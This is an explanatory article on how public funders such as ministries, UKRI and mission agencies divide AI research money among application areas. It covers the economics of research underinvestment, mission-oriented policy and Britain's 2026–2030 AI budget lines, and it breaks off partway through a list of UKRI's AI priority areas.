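# How public research funders decide which AI applications to prioritize

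## Who funds AI research and what they choose between

Governments, science agencies and charitable foundations pay for research into artificial intelligence (AI). They do so through grants to universities, contracts with companies, budgets for government laboratories and time on shared computers. No funder can pay for every proposed project, so each has to decide, openly or not, how much to give to each application area, such as medicine, defence, farming or disaster response. The usual economic reason for spending public money on this research is that companies neglect work whose benefits go mainly to other people.

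### The five kinds of funder

Ministries spend tax money that parliament has approved, and their ministers answer to parliament for the results. Ministries also write national AI strategies. They keep some research money for their own programmes and pass much of the rest to other bodies.

One of those bodies is the science council, which funds research across the disciplines, chiefly in universities. Examples are the US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which combines Britain's research councils with its innovation agency. Councils spend taxpayers' money and are not fully independent of government. In the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, the section headed *Grants to UKRI from the Secretary of State* lets the minister decide how much UKRI receives and on what conditions, and the next section lets the minister direct how UKRI allocates or spends those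 grants. When using these powers, the minister must have regard to the Haldane principle, which holds that decisions on individual proposals are best made after evaluating their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review (judgement by other researchers in the field). Roughly, this means that politicians may choose which subjects to fund but should not pick individual projects.

Mission agencies fund research to help them do another job. A health department looks for treatments and a defence department for military advantage, and each answers to government and legislature for results in its own field more than for supporting science in general. Such agencies can outspend the science councils. In 2024, the US health department supplied about 42% of federal AI grants by value, slightly more than the National Science Foundation, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey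 from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

Some governments also run agencies in which programme directors choose the projects. Each director, usually a scientist or engineer on a contract of a few years, gets a budget and a goal, and reviewers at most advise. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency in the United States and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency in Britain work this way. The directors answer to the head of the agency, who answers to a ministry. The American agency is also a mission agency, because it is part of the Defense Department.

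A philanthropy spends a donor's fortune or the income from an endowment. It answers to its trustees and to the donor, if alive and involved, and it must follow charity law. Because voters cannot remove its leaders, it can back causes that a minister would find hard to defend, but it can also neglect causes that the public cares about.

### One pound, from strategy to laboratory

The path of a pound that pays for an AI tool to read cancer scans begins with a national AI strategy. Before any money moves, the ministers and officials who write the strategy decide which goals to name, and in this example they include health.

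The finance ministry then decides how much to spend on research, as opposed to hospitals, roads and everything else, and how much each department and agency will receive. The University of Cambridge's *UKRI Unveils Record £38.6 Billion Investment Plan with New ‘Bucket’ Funding Model* reports that the British government's 2025 Spending Review committed £86 billion to public research and development, and that UKRI will invest £38.6 billion between 2026 and 2030.

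UKRI in turn has to divide its money. From April 2026 it puts most of its budget into three "buckets", which UKRI's *2026 budget allocations* lists as curiosity-driven research, strategic government and societal priorities, and support for innovative companies. A fourth bucket pays for the facilities and other foundations that support them. When the fourth is shared out proportionally among the other three, they take 50.6%, 26.7% and 22.7% of the 2026–27 portfolio in UKRI's own mapping. Cancer funding goes into the priorities bucket, and the criteria for a good proposal depend on the bucket. UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, wrote in *Ian Chapman maps the changes to UKRI’s budget between 2026 and 2030* that curiosity-driven work will compete on novelty and excellence, whereas for societal priorities UKRI may also weigh social impact, the applicants' record of delivery and additionality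 (whether the research would happen without public money).

Next, officials write a call for proposals. They decide the topic, the size of the grants, who may apply and the deadline. A call for AI in medical imaging excludes proposals on crop disease, however good they are. A panel of reviewers then ranks the proposals, and the funder supports them in order until the money runs out. Finally, the head of each winning laboratory chooses which cancer to study, whose scans to use and what kind of model to build. Those choices can determine whether the tool will ever work in a hospital with old scanners.

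The finance ministry compared departments, UKRI compared funding buckets, and the panel compared proposals within one call. Nobody at any of these stages compared cancer imaging with, say, flood warning. The way a country divides AI research money among application areas is largely a by-product of decisions about other things.

### Directed and responsive funding

The call for medical imaging was directed funding, in which the funder chooses a topic in advance and offers money for work on it. The alternative is responsive funding, in which applicants choose the topics and the funder selects from their proposals. The priorities then depend on which researchers apply, what interests them and what the reviewers admire.

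British terminology differs slightly. Since April 2025, UKRI's *Funding modes* has recognized two modes, "targeted" and "applicant led". It reserves the word "responsive" for applicant-led opportunities that have no restriction on remit and are always or regularly open. The two modes differ only in how free applicants are to develop their own ideas. Both can support small or large awards at any stage from basic research to a finished product.

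UKRI allots similar amounts to the two modes. For 2026–27, UKRI (2026) gives £815 million to applicant-led research, up from £737 million for the equivalent grants a year earlier, and £885 million to strategic programmes and targeted research. Both sums cover all of science, and neither shows how much goes to AI. A third stream, "quality-related" funding, is larger, at £2,258 million. Universities receive it as block grants, without answering a call or proposing a project, and may spend it on research as they see fit. If a university uses some of it to hire a machine learning specialist, public money goes to AI without a funder having decided that it should.

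### The classes of AI work

A funder can spend its AI money on general capability, meaning better methods for building AI systems whatever their use, or on AI applied to a particular field, such as drug discovery or crop forecasting. These applications include protective uses, which guard people against dangers such as cyberattacks or engineered disease, and humanitarian uses, which mainly serve people in poverty, in crisis or with neglected illnesses who cannot pay a commercial price.

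Public funders can also buy computing power and data for many projects to share. The argument for this is that academic researchers, small firms and charities cannot afford the machines on which large companies train their models. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025), an advocacy paper for the Computing Research Association, urged the US government to fund two such schemes fully: the National AI Research Resource, for researchers in general, and a Department of Energy programme for scientific and national security problems. Shared computing only postpones the choice between application areas, because somebody still has to decide who gets time on the machines.

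AI safety research fits this scheme badly because it is defined by its aim, preventing harm from AI systems themselves, rather than by a field such as health or farming. A safety team can study the reliability of a medical model, a military one or a chatbot. Safety research also differs from using AI for protection. In computer security, for example, training a model to spot malicious software is a protective use, while testing whether a model will write malicious software on request is safety research.

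Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition that includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation is safety research. They observe that many people in the field speak and act as if it mainly concerned catastrophic risks from future systems, which leaves such work at the margin. The safety share of a funder's existing grants can be small under the narrow definition and several times larger under the broad one. The broad definition also depends on a project's aims, which grant records may describe far less well than its methods.

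Many projects belong to several classes at once. A grant to check whether a model for diagnosing tuberculosis makes dangerous mistakes in rural clinics is health, humanitarian and safety research. General capability research also overlaps with safety research. Taufer and colleagues' list of open questions in foundational AI research includes how models scale and how they can learn from limited data, but also three standard safety topics: how to interpret a model's decisions, how to prevent adversarial attacks and how to align its behaviour with a society's values. Assigning each grant to a single class will therefore understate some classes, while allowing several will make the shares add up to more than 100%.

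Statistics on private money have the same weakness. Stanford HAI sorts private AI investment into 25 categories, and the largest, at $143.2 billion in 2025, combines infrastructure, models, research and governance. Medical and healthcare companies received $11.8 billion, defence companies $5.3 billion and education technology companies $1.4 billion. No category isolates safety or humanitarian use.

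### Public research money beside private investment

Private investment in AI is far larger than any public budget described so far. In 2025, AI firms raised $258.7 billion in venture capital, which is money invested in young companies in return for shares. That was 61% of the world total, according to *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment that year at $344.7 billion, including $285.9 billion in the United States. The two totals differ partly because Stanford HAI includes private equity and uses the database Quid, while the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* uses another database, Preqin.

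US federal grants for AI came to about $5 billion in 2024. The American private figure is more than fifty times larger, but the two are hardly comparable because most of the private money is not for research. A company that raises a billion dollars may spend it over several years on chips, electricity, sales staff and office leases. In the OECD's figures, firms that provide computing infrastructure and hosting raised $109.3 billion of the 2025 total, and deals above $100 million made up 73% of that total. Stanford HAI's even larger figure of $581.7 billion for "corporate investment" adds mergers, minority stakes and public share offerings. When one company buys another, the money goes to the sellers and need not pay for any additional researchers.

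Total capital spending is misleading for a related reason. It includes data centres, and the same data centre may both train experimental models and serve paying customers. Some of the best-known figures are also only plans. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in Stargate, a data-centre venture, by 2029. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* criticizes figures that mix actual expenditure with soft commitments and multi-year political plans. Public and private funding can also be hard to separate. Chinese state-backed investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, which tallies of private investment or research grants can easily miss.

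Comparing research with research is fairer. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) does this for 2023. It multiplies each economy's total investment in research and development, taken from its national accounts, by an estimate of AI's share, which is the average of AI's shares of patents and scientific publications.

| Economy | AI research and development, 2023 (€ billion) | Public sector | Private sector |
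|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89.8 | 26% | 74% |
| European Union | 33.4 | 16% | 84% |
| Japan | 10.5 | 11% | 89% |
| United Kingdom | 5.0 | 43% | 57% |
| Canada | 2.6 | 46% | 54% |

On these estimates, private AI research was about three times as large as public AI research in the United States and about five times as large in the European Union, with a much smaller gap in Britain. According to the same work, research and development made up only about 15% of private AI investment in the European Union, and most of the rest went on specialists' pay, software and equipment.

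The estimates are rough. Research counts as public if it takes place in public administration and defence, education, or health and social work, regardless of who funds it, so a state grant to a company counts as private and a company's contract with a university counts as public. The method also counts a share of all research in those sectors as AI research. For the United States, that yields about €23 billion of public AI research in 2023, whereas Stanford HAI, which adds up individual federal awards that it identifies as AI-related, finds just under $5 billion for the same year. Private AI investment has more than tripled since 2023, according to Stanford HAI, so the private share of AI research has probably grown, but nobody has yet published comparable figures that show by how much.

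## The case for steering public money, and what "underfunded" means

A public funder needs a reason to add money to what companies already spend on AI research, and another reason to favour one application area over another. Economists have had a standard justification for public research spending since about 1960, but they still disagree about whether governments should also choose the direction of the research.

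### Why companies do too little research

The justification comes mainly from Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, two economists who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military. Nelson's 1959 paper, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, is about research done without a particular product in mind. In the abstract of a later essay on the paper, Nelson restates its main point, which is that basic research makes later inventions possible, often across a wide and unpredictable range. A company that pays for such research cannot count on the inventions being in its own line of business, so other companies may get much of the benefit.

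Arrow (1962) gave a more general account in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treating invention as the production of information. Producing information is risky because nobody knows what an experiment will find. A company can insure a factory against fire but not a research project against failure, since the insurance would weaken the researchers' incentive to succeed.

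Information is also hard to sell. Buyers cannot tell what a discovery is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Patents solve only part of this problem. If one company finds that a metal resists heat, a rival can use that finding to choose chemically related metals to test, and will probably pay nothing for it. Employees who change jobs also take knowledge with them.

Finally, an extra user adds almost nothing to the cost of a discovery. Once somebody has found a better way to train a model on scarce data, society gains most if everyone can use the method for free. But then the discoverer earns nothing from it, and charging any price would lead some people to do without it.

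Arrow concluded that companies will do less research than society would want, and that the shortfall will be greatest in basic research. Economists use the term "spillovers" for benefits that go to people who didn't pay for the research. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) cites an estimate that innovation brings society about twice the return it brings the innovators. Because this is an average, it doesn't help a funder choose between a medical project and a farming one.

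Nelson later came to think this account was incomplete. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he called his own early paper and Arrow's "period pieces" and objected to explaining universities only as a remedy for market failure, since that does not explain why universities do the job well. He also noted that most modern academic research is in fields oriented toward practical problems, such as cancer research and computer science. The old division of labour, in which the state pays for pure science and companies pay for applications, is therefore of little use for AI, where one project often does both.

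### Why research can go in the wrong direction

Arrow's argument was mainly about the amount of research, but he also saw a possible bias against major inventions. An inventor who slightly lowers the cost of making a product can charge manufacturers the whole saving as a royalty, so the product's price stays the same. When an invention cuts the cost drastically, the most profitable royalty lets the price fall, and consumers keep part of the gain. Because the inventor collects a smaller share of the benefit from drastic inventions, some worthwhile ones may be unprofitable.

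Many economists think that governments should support research in general and leave the choice of topics to the market. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) takes a position between that view and state planning. He uses the theory of directed technical change, which studies how prices, profits and market size steer research towards some technologies and away from others. Past advances in a technology can make further advances in it easier, so an early bias towards that technology may grow.

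Acemoglu lists five reasons why the market may not steer technology in the best direction. Some technologies, such as fossil fuels, do harm that their prices leave out. Others earn higher mark-ups over cost, which attract too much research. Scientists may favour the work that brings the most prestige, and Acemoglu suspects that AI researchers' admiration for systems that match human performance has pushed the field towards automation. Companies also ignore effects on inequality, and they may fail to coordinate a move to a better technology. He tries to measure only the harms and the mark-ups, because officials can estimate those without guessing which technology will succeed.

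| Choice of technology | Socially best ratio as a fraction of the market's ratio | Estimated welfare loss |
|---|---|---|
| Automation against technology that complements workers | 0.82 | About 1% of consumption |
| Curative against preventive medicine | 0.43 to 0.45 | 5% to 6% of health care consumption |
| Fossil-fuel against clean technology | 0.44 to 0.57 | 2% to 3% |

In the first row, the best ratio of automation to worker-complementing technology is 18% below the ratio the market produces. If Acemoglu halves his estimate of how much workers' pay exceeds what they could earn elsewhere, the difference shrinks to 9% and the loss to 0.2% of consumption. The figures for medicine are indirect because detailed data on preventive and curative innovation do not exist. He instead estimated how research responds to incentives from medical articles on 279 diseases, then added the difference in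 mark-ups. The climate figures count only the damage that carbon does to the United States. With worldwide damage included, the best amount of fossil-fuel innovation falls nearly to zero. Acemoglu asks readers to treat all the results with "ample caution", and they are better evidence that distortions can be large than of their exact size.

He and two other economists have since applied the argument to AI at work. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They imagine different AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides an untrained person through every repair, which makes a mechanic's training worthless. Another recommends tests to a qualified mechanic, completes the paperwork and generates practice cases. If an airline's mechanics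 earn more than they could elsewhere, replacing their skills lets shareholders take the difference, so managers may choose the first tool even when it lowers total productivity.

Acemoglu and colleagues want public grants for research on how people and AI systems can work together, because some combinations perform worse than the person or the system alone. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024 by its own count, which is lower than Stanford HAI's. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is enough to influence the field. They concede that public money can bypass the competition that sorts good ideas from bad ones, and suggest competitive prizes as a safeguard. Acemoglu repeated the call to redirect AI in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (July 2026).

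The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, also wants more equal outcomes but doubts that the proposal makes clear what pro-worker AI is. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) takes up that criticism and adds that a technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that planners in Washington cannot foresee. The objection is serious for research funders, because they would have to write the definition into a call and reviewers would have to apply it years before anybody used the tool. A system that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work raises the value of nurses' skills and may lower the value of doctors'. Acemoglu and colleagues regard only technologies that create new tasks as unambiguously pro-worker. They also assume that machines that can outperform people at everything are still far off. If they are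 wrong about that, research on collaboration could lose much of its value before it reaches a workplace.

Hopenhayn and Squintani show that researchers could still crowd into the wrong problems even if every price were right. Suppose two researchers can each work on a problem worth 10 or one worth 6, and each has an even chance of solving the problem they choose. If they split up, the expected value is 5 + 3 = 8. If both choose the larger problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%, so the expected value is 7.5. Yet each prefers the larger problem, because an equal share of its expected value is 3.75, compared with 3 for working alone on the smaller one.

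In the general version, *m* researchers work on a problem worth *z* and solve it with probability *P*(*m*). Each can expect an equal part of the reward:

*z* × *P*(*m*) / *m*

Researchers move between problems until this average is the same everywhere. Society would do best if they moved until the contribution of the last researcher to join each problem, *z* × *P*′(*m*), were the same everywhere. That contribution is smaller than the average because a newcomer's success partly replaces success that someone else would have had. In most models of research races, the difference is greatest for the most attractive problems, which therefore draw too many people.

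In Hopenhayn and Squintani's rough calculation, the best allocation of researchers is worth up to about 20% more than the market's when researchers cannot change problems later. The gap can be much larger when they can, partly because competing researchers have no reason to leave a valuable problem for later, even though it would still be there to solve. Patents do not help, since they reward solutions and give nobody a claim on an unsolved problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidizing less profitable or less feasible lines of research. So a public funder that gives the most money to the AI topic with the most applicants may make the crowding worse.

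Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find a further distortion, in which companies race for easy inventions and neglect more valuable ones. Companies also pursue difficult inventions if they can keep more of the value. To correct this, a policy has to consider inventions that companies could have made but didn't, but patents and prizes reward only the inventions they make. In an earlier abstract, reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), Bryan and Lemus warned that such rewards may leave society worse off than no policy.

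Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, illustrate the race with a vaccine and a drug for the same disease. The vaccine is worth 10 and the drug 6, but whichever is invented second adds only half its value. Inventing the vaccine first therefore yields 10 + 3 = 13, while inventing the drug first yields 6 + 5 = 11. But if the drug is much quicker to develop, a company that fears being beaten will work on the drug. Higher rewards for the whole field attract more competitors, which strengthens that fear, so they can speed up research while worsening its direction.

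Bryan and colleagues then estimated the size of the effect from company projects in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. A planner who cared only about social value would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines. Most of the gap arose because companies could not collect the full value of a vaccine, but 10.2% would have remained even if they could. Their proposed remedies include research subsidies for specific projects and advance promises to buy a product at a price that reflects its value. They mention machine-learning breakthroughs in drug discovery as one change that can draw a crowd into a field.

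### Missions and their critics

Mission-oriented innovation policy organizes research spending around a stated public goal in order to correct the direction of research on a large scale. Its best-known advocate is Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, who set out five criteria for a mission in a 2018 report for the European Commission. A mission should be bold and matter to many people; have a measurable target and a deadline; involve ambitious but realistic research; bring together several disciplines, industries and kinds of organization; and allow many competing solutions to emerge from the bottom up. Halving flood deaths in a river basin within ten years could meet these criteria. Becoming a world leader in AI would fail them because nobody could say when the country had succeeded, and because it is defined by a technology rather than a problem to solve.

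The theory behind missions goes beyond Arrow's. A paper from the RSA, a British charity, describes a state that helps create and shape markets as well as repair them, setting a direction from above while leaving room for experiment below. The paper distinguishes this approach from older industrial policy, which supported chosen sectors. Its examples of the approach are the Apollo moon landings and Germany's transition to renewable energy. The Institute on Governance's *Mission Driven Research and Innovation* (2022) also places Mazzucato's ideas in an older tradition that includes Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

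*Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012) argues that those two precedents are the wrong models for programmes on social problems such as climate change. In a paper for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Mowery, Nelson and Martin reach the same conclusion about climate policy and recommend other historical examples. Both earlier projects had one customer, the US government, which wanted a particular device and could afford almost any price. A low-carbon heating system has to suit millions of households that can refuse to buy it. Similarly, a flood forecast saves lives only if local officials trust it and residents act on it.

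Foray and colleagues do accept that mission programmes "can be of great value" if their design fits the particular problem and its context (quoted in the blog post *Research Policy covers grand challenges*, 2012).

In 2012, the innovation policy researchers Matthias Weber and Harald Rohracher offered a different justification. They argued that market failure cannot explain why an innovative economy may still fail to change in ways society needs, and they described four further kinds of failure. A country may lack a shared direction, it may not learn what users need, its ministries may work against one another, or nobody may monitor progress and change course. For example, a good flood forecasting model can fail because the weather service and the emergency service have different plans. More research money would not fix that, so finding one of these failures does not show that research on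 the subject is underfunded.

Critics doubt that governments can set directions well. Karl Wennberg and Christian Sandström, who edited the 2022 collection *Questioning the Entrepreneurial State*, argue that officials lack the necessary information and incentives, that interest groups capture targeted programmes, and that governments do better to improve the general conditions for enterprise. In *Grand Challenges, Pasteur's Quadrant, and the Knowledge Problem*, Nicolai Foss also objects to the choice of goals, writing that funders' lists of great challenges nearly always include climate change and inequality but seldom immigration or slow economic growth. *Back Down to Earth*, in Boston Review, argues that the moon landings excited the public, whereas a mission to reduce inequality would make passionate enemies among large groups of voters.

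Defenders of missions reply that a government does not have to pick a winner if it sets a problem and lets many teams compete to solve it. They add that research always has some direction, and that leaving it to companies means accepting the direction they choose. Acemoglu is more cautious. He agrees that bureaucrats may do worse than markets, so he would have governments act on distortions they can measure. That approach works well for pollution but less well for a mission whose benefits nobody can yet price. Competition among solutions does not resolve Foss's objection, because somebody still has to choose the problem.

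Research can also change direction without a mission. According to a review published by the European Commission (2024), research universities can move "spontaneously" towards subjects of high social relevance if they have enough money, autonomy and leadership. If that is true of AI, a funder could strengthen universities and let researchers choose what to study.

### A rule for deciding what is underfunded

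Neither side's argument tells a funder how much money an area should get. Arrow gave the formal answer in 1962: spend on research until the expected social benefit of the last unit equals what the same money would achieve elsewhere. By this rule an area is underfunded if one more unit of money would do more good there than in its present use. For an area *i*, the gain from one more unit is

gain*ᵢ* = *aᵢ* × *sᵢ*

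Here *aᵢ* is additionality, the amount of new research that one more unit of public money produces. If a company receives a £1 million grant and cuts its own research spending by £700,000, only £300,000 of research is new, so additionality is 0.3. *sᵢ* is the social value of each added unit of research, including the benefit to companies, their customers and everyone else.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a funder is choosing between research on a commercial medical imaging tool and research on a flood forecasting system for poor districts. The imaging research has a high social value, 5, but companies would pay for most of it anyway, so its additionality is 0.3 and the gain from funding it is 1.5. The flood forecasting research has a social value of only 3, but almost nobody else would pay for it, so its additionality is 0.9 and the gain is 2.7. The next pound should go to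 flood forecasting, although imaging research is more valuable in itself.

The ranking changes easily.

| Assumption | Gain from imaging | Gain from flood forecasting | Better use of the next pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | Flood forecasting |
| Companies have less interest in the imaging tool | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | Imaging |
| A development bank would probably have paid for the forecasts | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | Imaging |
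| Warnings reach only half the households | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 | Imaging |

A funder does not always need exact figures. With the other starting values unchanged, flood forecasting stays ahead as long as its additionality is above 0.5. Officials who are confident that most of the work would not happen without their funding can choose flood forecasting, even if they cannot say whether the true figure is 0.7 or 0.9.

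The rule applies only to the next unit of money, because funders usually support the best projects first. Suppose each extra £10 million lowers the social value of further flood research by 0.5, while the gain from imaging stays at 1.5. After £20 million, the gain from flood forecasting is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is still higher. After about £27 million, the two gains are equal and flood forecasting is no longer underfunded. Anyone who argues that an area deserves more money should therefore also say how much.

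Additionality is hard to observe because it depends on what would have happened without the grant. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) records a long-running dispute about it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has said that government-developed technologies crowd out private investment. ITIF, a think tank that favours public support for technology, replies that federal money for basic and applied research does the opposite. Either can be right about a particular project. If a public grant leads companies to spend more of their own money, additionality can exceed 1.

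A high leverage ratio means that a lot of private money was invested alongside each public pound. It does not prove that the public money caused the private investment, because the companies may have intended to invest anyway. Britain has a target for leverage, and a funder that pursues leverage may favour commercial projects to which public money makes little difference.

Another difficulty is that researchers are scarce. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume a fixed number of them, so a specialist who joins one project has to leave another. That may be nearly true of AI, at least in the short run. Acemoglu and colleagues report that industry hired close to 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. If a grant draws a machine learning specialist from crop disease to flood forecasting, the funder should subtract the value of the lost crop research from the value of the added flood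 research. Public projects can also change what companies work on. Bryan and colleagues note that when large non-profit organizations compete for a valuable long-term invention, they may push companies towards short-term ones.

Social value is no easier to estimate. Spillovers may be large across the economy, but they spread so widely that they are hard to measure for a single project, according to *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Arrow thought that funders could at best look at past rates of return and adjust spending accordingly, which is little help with new kinds of AI. The estimate also depends on a moral choice, so two funders who agree on every fact can disagree about which area is underfunded. A flood warning for a poor district counts for little if a funder measures benefit by what people would pay, but it may count for more than a commercial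 imaging tool if the funder measures benefit by lives saved.

### Weaker tests in common use

Because both terms are so uncertain, advocates and funders often rely on simpler tests. The simplest is an area's share of the budget. Whether a share is enough depends on how many promising projects the area has, so 1% may be enough for one area while 30% may be too little for another. The share also depends on how grants are classified, and it leaves out spending by companies, charities and other governments.

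A better test compares an area's share of spending with its share of the problem, such as the burden of a disease or the expected losses from a disaster. Health researchers often measure burden in years of healthy life lost. This comparison can reveal neglect. Acemoglu estimates that when a disease's burden in a country rises by 1%, research on it there rises by only about 0.11% in the long run. But research can't necessarily reduce a problem just because it is large. Where a cheap cure already exists, funding clinics may do far more good than funding a new AI model.

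Spending in proportion to burden is the best policy only under special conditions. Suppose that an area has burden *B* and total research spending *x*, that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, and that *k* measures how easily research reduces the burden. The social value of the next unit is then

*s* = *k* × *B* / *x*

If *k* and additionality are the same in every area, the next unit of spending brings equal gains everywhere exactly when spending is proportional to burden. If they differ between areas, comparing spending with burden can favor the wrong area. For example, if one disease has a burden of 10 and spending of 50, and another has a burden of 5 and spending of 20, the second gets less for its burden and looks neglected. But if research on the first is twice as effective, with *k* at 2 instead of 1, the next unit of spending gains 0.4 on the first disease and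 only 0.25 on the second.

The third test compares spending with the funder's own stated goals. If a national strategy lists health, farming and safety as priorities but the budget includes no money for safety, citizens can fairly ask why. The test requires no estimate of social value, and it holds officials to a choice they have already made in public. It cannot show whether that choice was good. A government can fund every goal in its strategy and still neglect an area the strategy leaves out, and it can underspend on a foolish goal without doing harm.

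## How national AI strategies become budget lines

Citizens need a published amount for each of a government's AI goals to compare its spending with those goals. Britain publishes a detailed research budget with a line for AI, but the public cannot see how much of it will go to safety, health or any other purpose. India and Canada have published amounts for AI safety, and both are small. The European Union and China have published AI strategies without any such amount.

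### Britain's AI line

In the 2025 Spending Review, the British finance ministry (HM Treasury) set departmental budgets up to 2029–30, including £86 billion for research and development. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which has since become part of a larger business ministry, received £58.5 billion of this, about two-thirds. The rest went to other departments, such as defence. In October 2025, DSIT published plans for £55.4 billion of its share (DSIT, 2025).

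| Recipient | 2026–27 to 2029–30 (£ million) |
|---|---|
| UKRI | 38,586 |
| European Union programmes, including Horizon Europe | 8,716 |
| UK Space Agency | 2,798 |
| Met Office (weather and climate) | 1,467 |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 1,220 |
| Office for Life Sciences | 925 |
| National academies | 910 |
| National Measurement System | 558 |
| AI Security Institute | 240 |

The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks, is the only recipient that works entirely on AI. Its £60 million a year is less than the £66 million it had in 2025–26, and DSIT described the sum as enough to maintain current operations. The other recipients also do AI research, but the table doesn't show how much. The Met Office, for example, may spend part of its money on machine learning for weather forecasts.

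UKRI divided its own share in December 2025. Over four years it plans to spend £14.5 billion on curiosity-driven research, £8.3 billion on government and societal priorities, £7.4 billion on innovative companies and £8.4 billion on the foundations that support all three. *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* lists £1,133 million for AI under government priorities and £452 million under companies, or £1,584 million in total after rounding. That is about 4% of UKRI's budget, slightly more than life sciences receives from the same two categories and almost three times as much as defence.

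UKRI's total planned spending on AI is less clear. In the foreword to UKRI's AI framework, Charlotte Deane, who is responsible for its AI programme, wrote that more than £1.6 billion would go directly to the AI sector and that this was only part of the investment. UKRI's five-year strategy, however, gives "more than £1.6 billion" as the total, including AI work in curiosity-driven research and other programmes. If Deane is right, UKRI will spend an unknown further amount on AI in fields such as medicine and farming, but the strategy's total would leave hardly anything for those fields, because the AI line alone is £1,584 million.

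The budget's categories come from the government's industrial strategy, which picks out eight sectors for economic growth. In previous years UKRI mainly announced how much each research council would get. In *The great UKRI budget shake-up*, Salmon and Coe, journalists at the higher education website Wonkhe, point out that the priorities and companies buckets now have no breakdown by council. Each industrial sector has its own item instead, and AI is one of four items within digital technology. Salmon and Coe conclude that UKRI's centre has much more control over what gets funded, while the councils concentrate on delivery. Disaster relief is not one of the sectors, so a team that wants to use AI for it has to seek funding under AI or "wider priorities".

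UKRI set its AI budget before it published an AI strategy. The government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, UKRI published its allocations that December, and UKRI's AI framework followed in February 2026. The framework can therefore guide how UKRI spends the £1,584 million, but it could not have determined the amount.

### More for AI, less for wider priorities

Within the priorities bucket, the AI line grows from £143 million in 2026–27 to £397 million in 2029–30. Over the same years, the line for wider priorities (climate resilience, food, animal and plant health, and space) falls from £651 million to £510 million, a 22% cut before inflation.

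| Priorities bucket | 2026–27 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £143 million | £397 million |
| Wider priorities | £651 million | £510 million |
| AI as a share of the whole bucket | 7% | 18% |
| AI as a share of the industrial-sector lines | 15% | 32% |

The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), a charity that lobbies for research spending, complained the day after the allocations came out that UKRI had not explained how it chose the amounts for each sector. CaSE's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (2025) also objects that nobody can compare the new budget with earlier ones, which makes it hard to tell a real cut from money moved to another heading. UKRI accepts that direct comparison is impossible.

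CaSE reports that AI will rise from 15% to 32% of the bucket's annual budget, but those percentages are correct only as shares of the lines for industrial sectors, which make up about half of the bucket. In 2026–27, AI receives £143 million of the bucket's £1,924 million, or 7%. The error matters to the argument that AI is crowding out other public goals, because AI will take less than a fifth of the bucket by 2030, not a third, although its share will still more than double. CaSE also reports that the life sciences share will fall from 31% to 19%. These figures appear to have the same narrower base and imply a drop from roughly £290 million to £240 million a year.

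CaSE suggests that the wider priorities may be shrinking because old commitments are ending while UKRI moves money towards the industrial sectors. That would explain the cut but not justify it. UKRI may have compared the value of further spending on AI with that of spending on, say, climate resilience, but outsiders can't check this without a published rationale.

The figures also do not show a fall in AI research for climate or food. UKRI expects AI to be used in all its priority programmes, so money for a model that predicts crop disease might come from the AI line, the food line or the farming technology line. Spending on AI for food could therefore rise even if the food budget falls.

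All these amounts are plans. UKRI manages its budget as a portfolio and may move money during the year, and the Treasury has already reduced the departmental budgets that the money comes from. Research counts as capital spending in the national accounts. *The Budget* (Coe, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government announced a 1% cut to every department's capital budget to help pay for defence, and that the October Budget cut another 1% from 2027–28 to 2029–30. If the ministry passed the whole 2% on to UKRI, UKRI would lose about £200 million in 2029–30, equal to half of that year's AI line in the priorities bucket. The government will also hold another spending review (HM Treasury, *Budget 2026*, 2026).

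### Six priority areas without a budget

UKRI's AI framework, which OECD records describe as its first dedicated AI strategy, has six priority areas:

- developing AI technology
- using AI to transform research
- skills and talent
- innovation and adoption, for economic growth and the benefit of society
- responsible and trustworthy AI
- data and computing infrastructure

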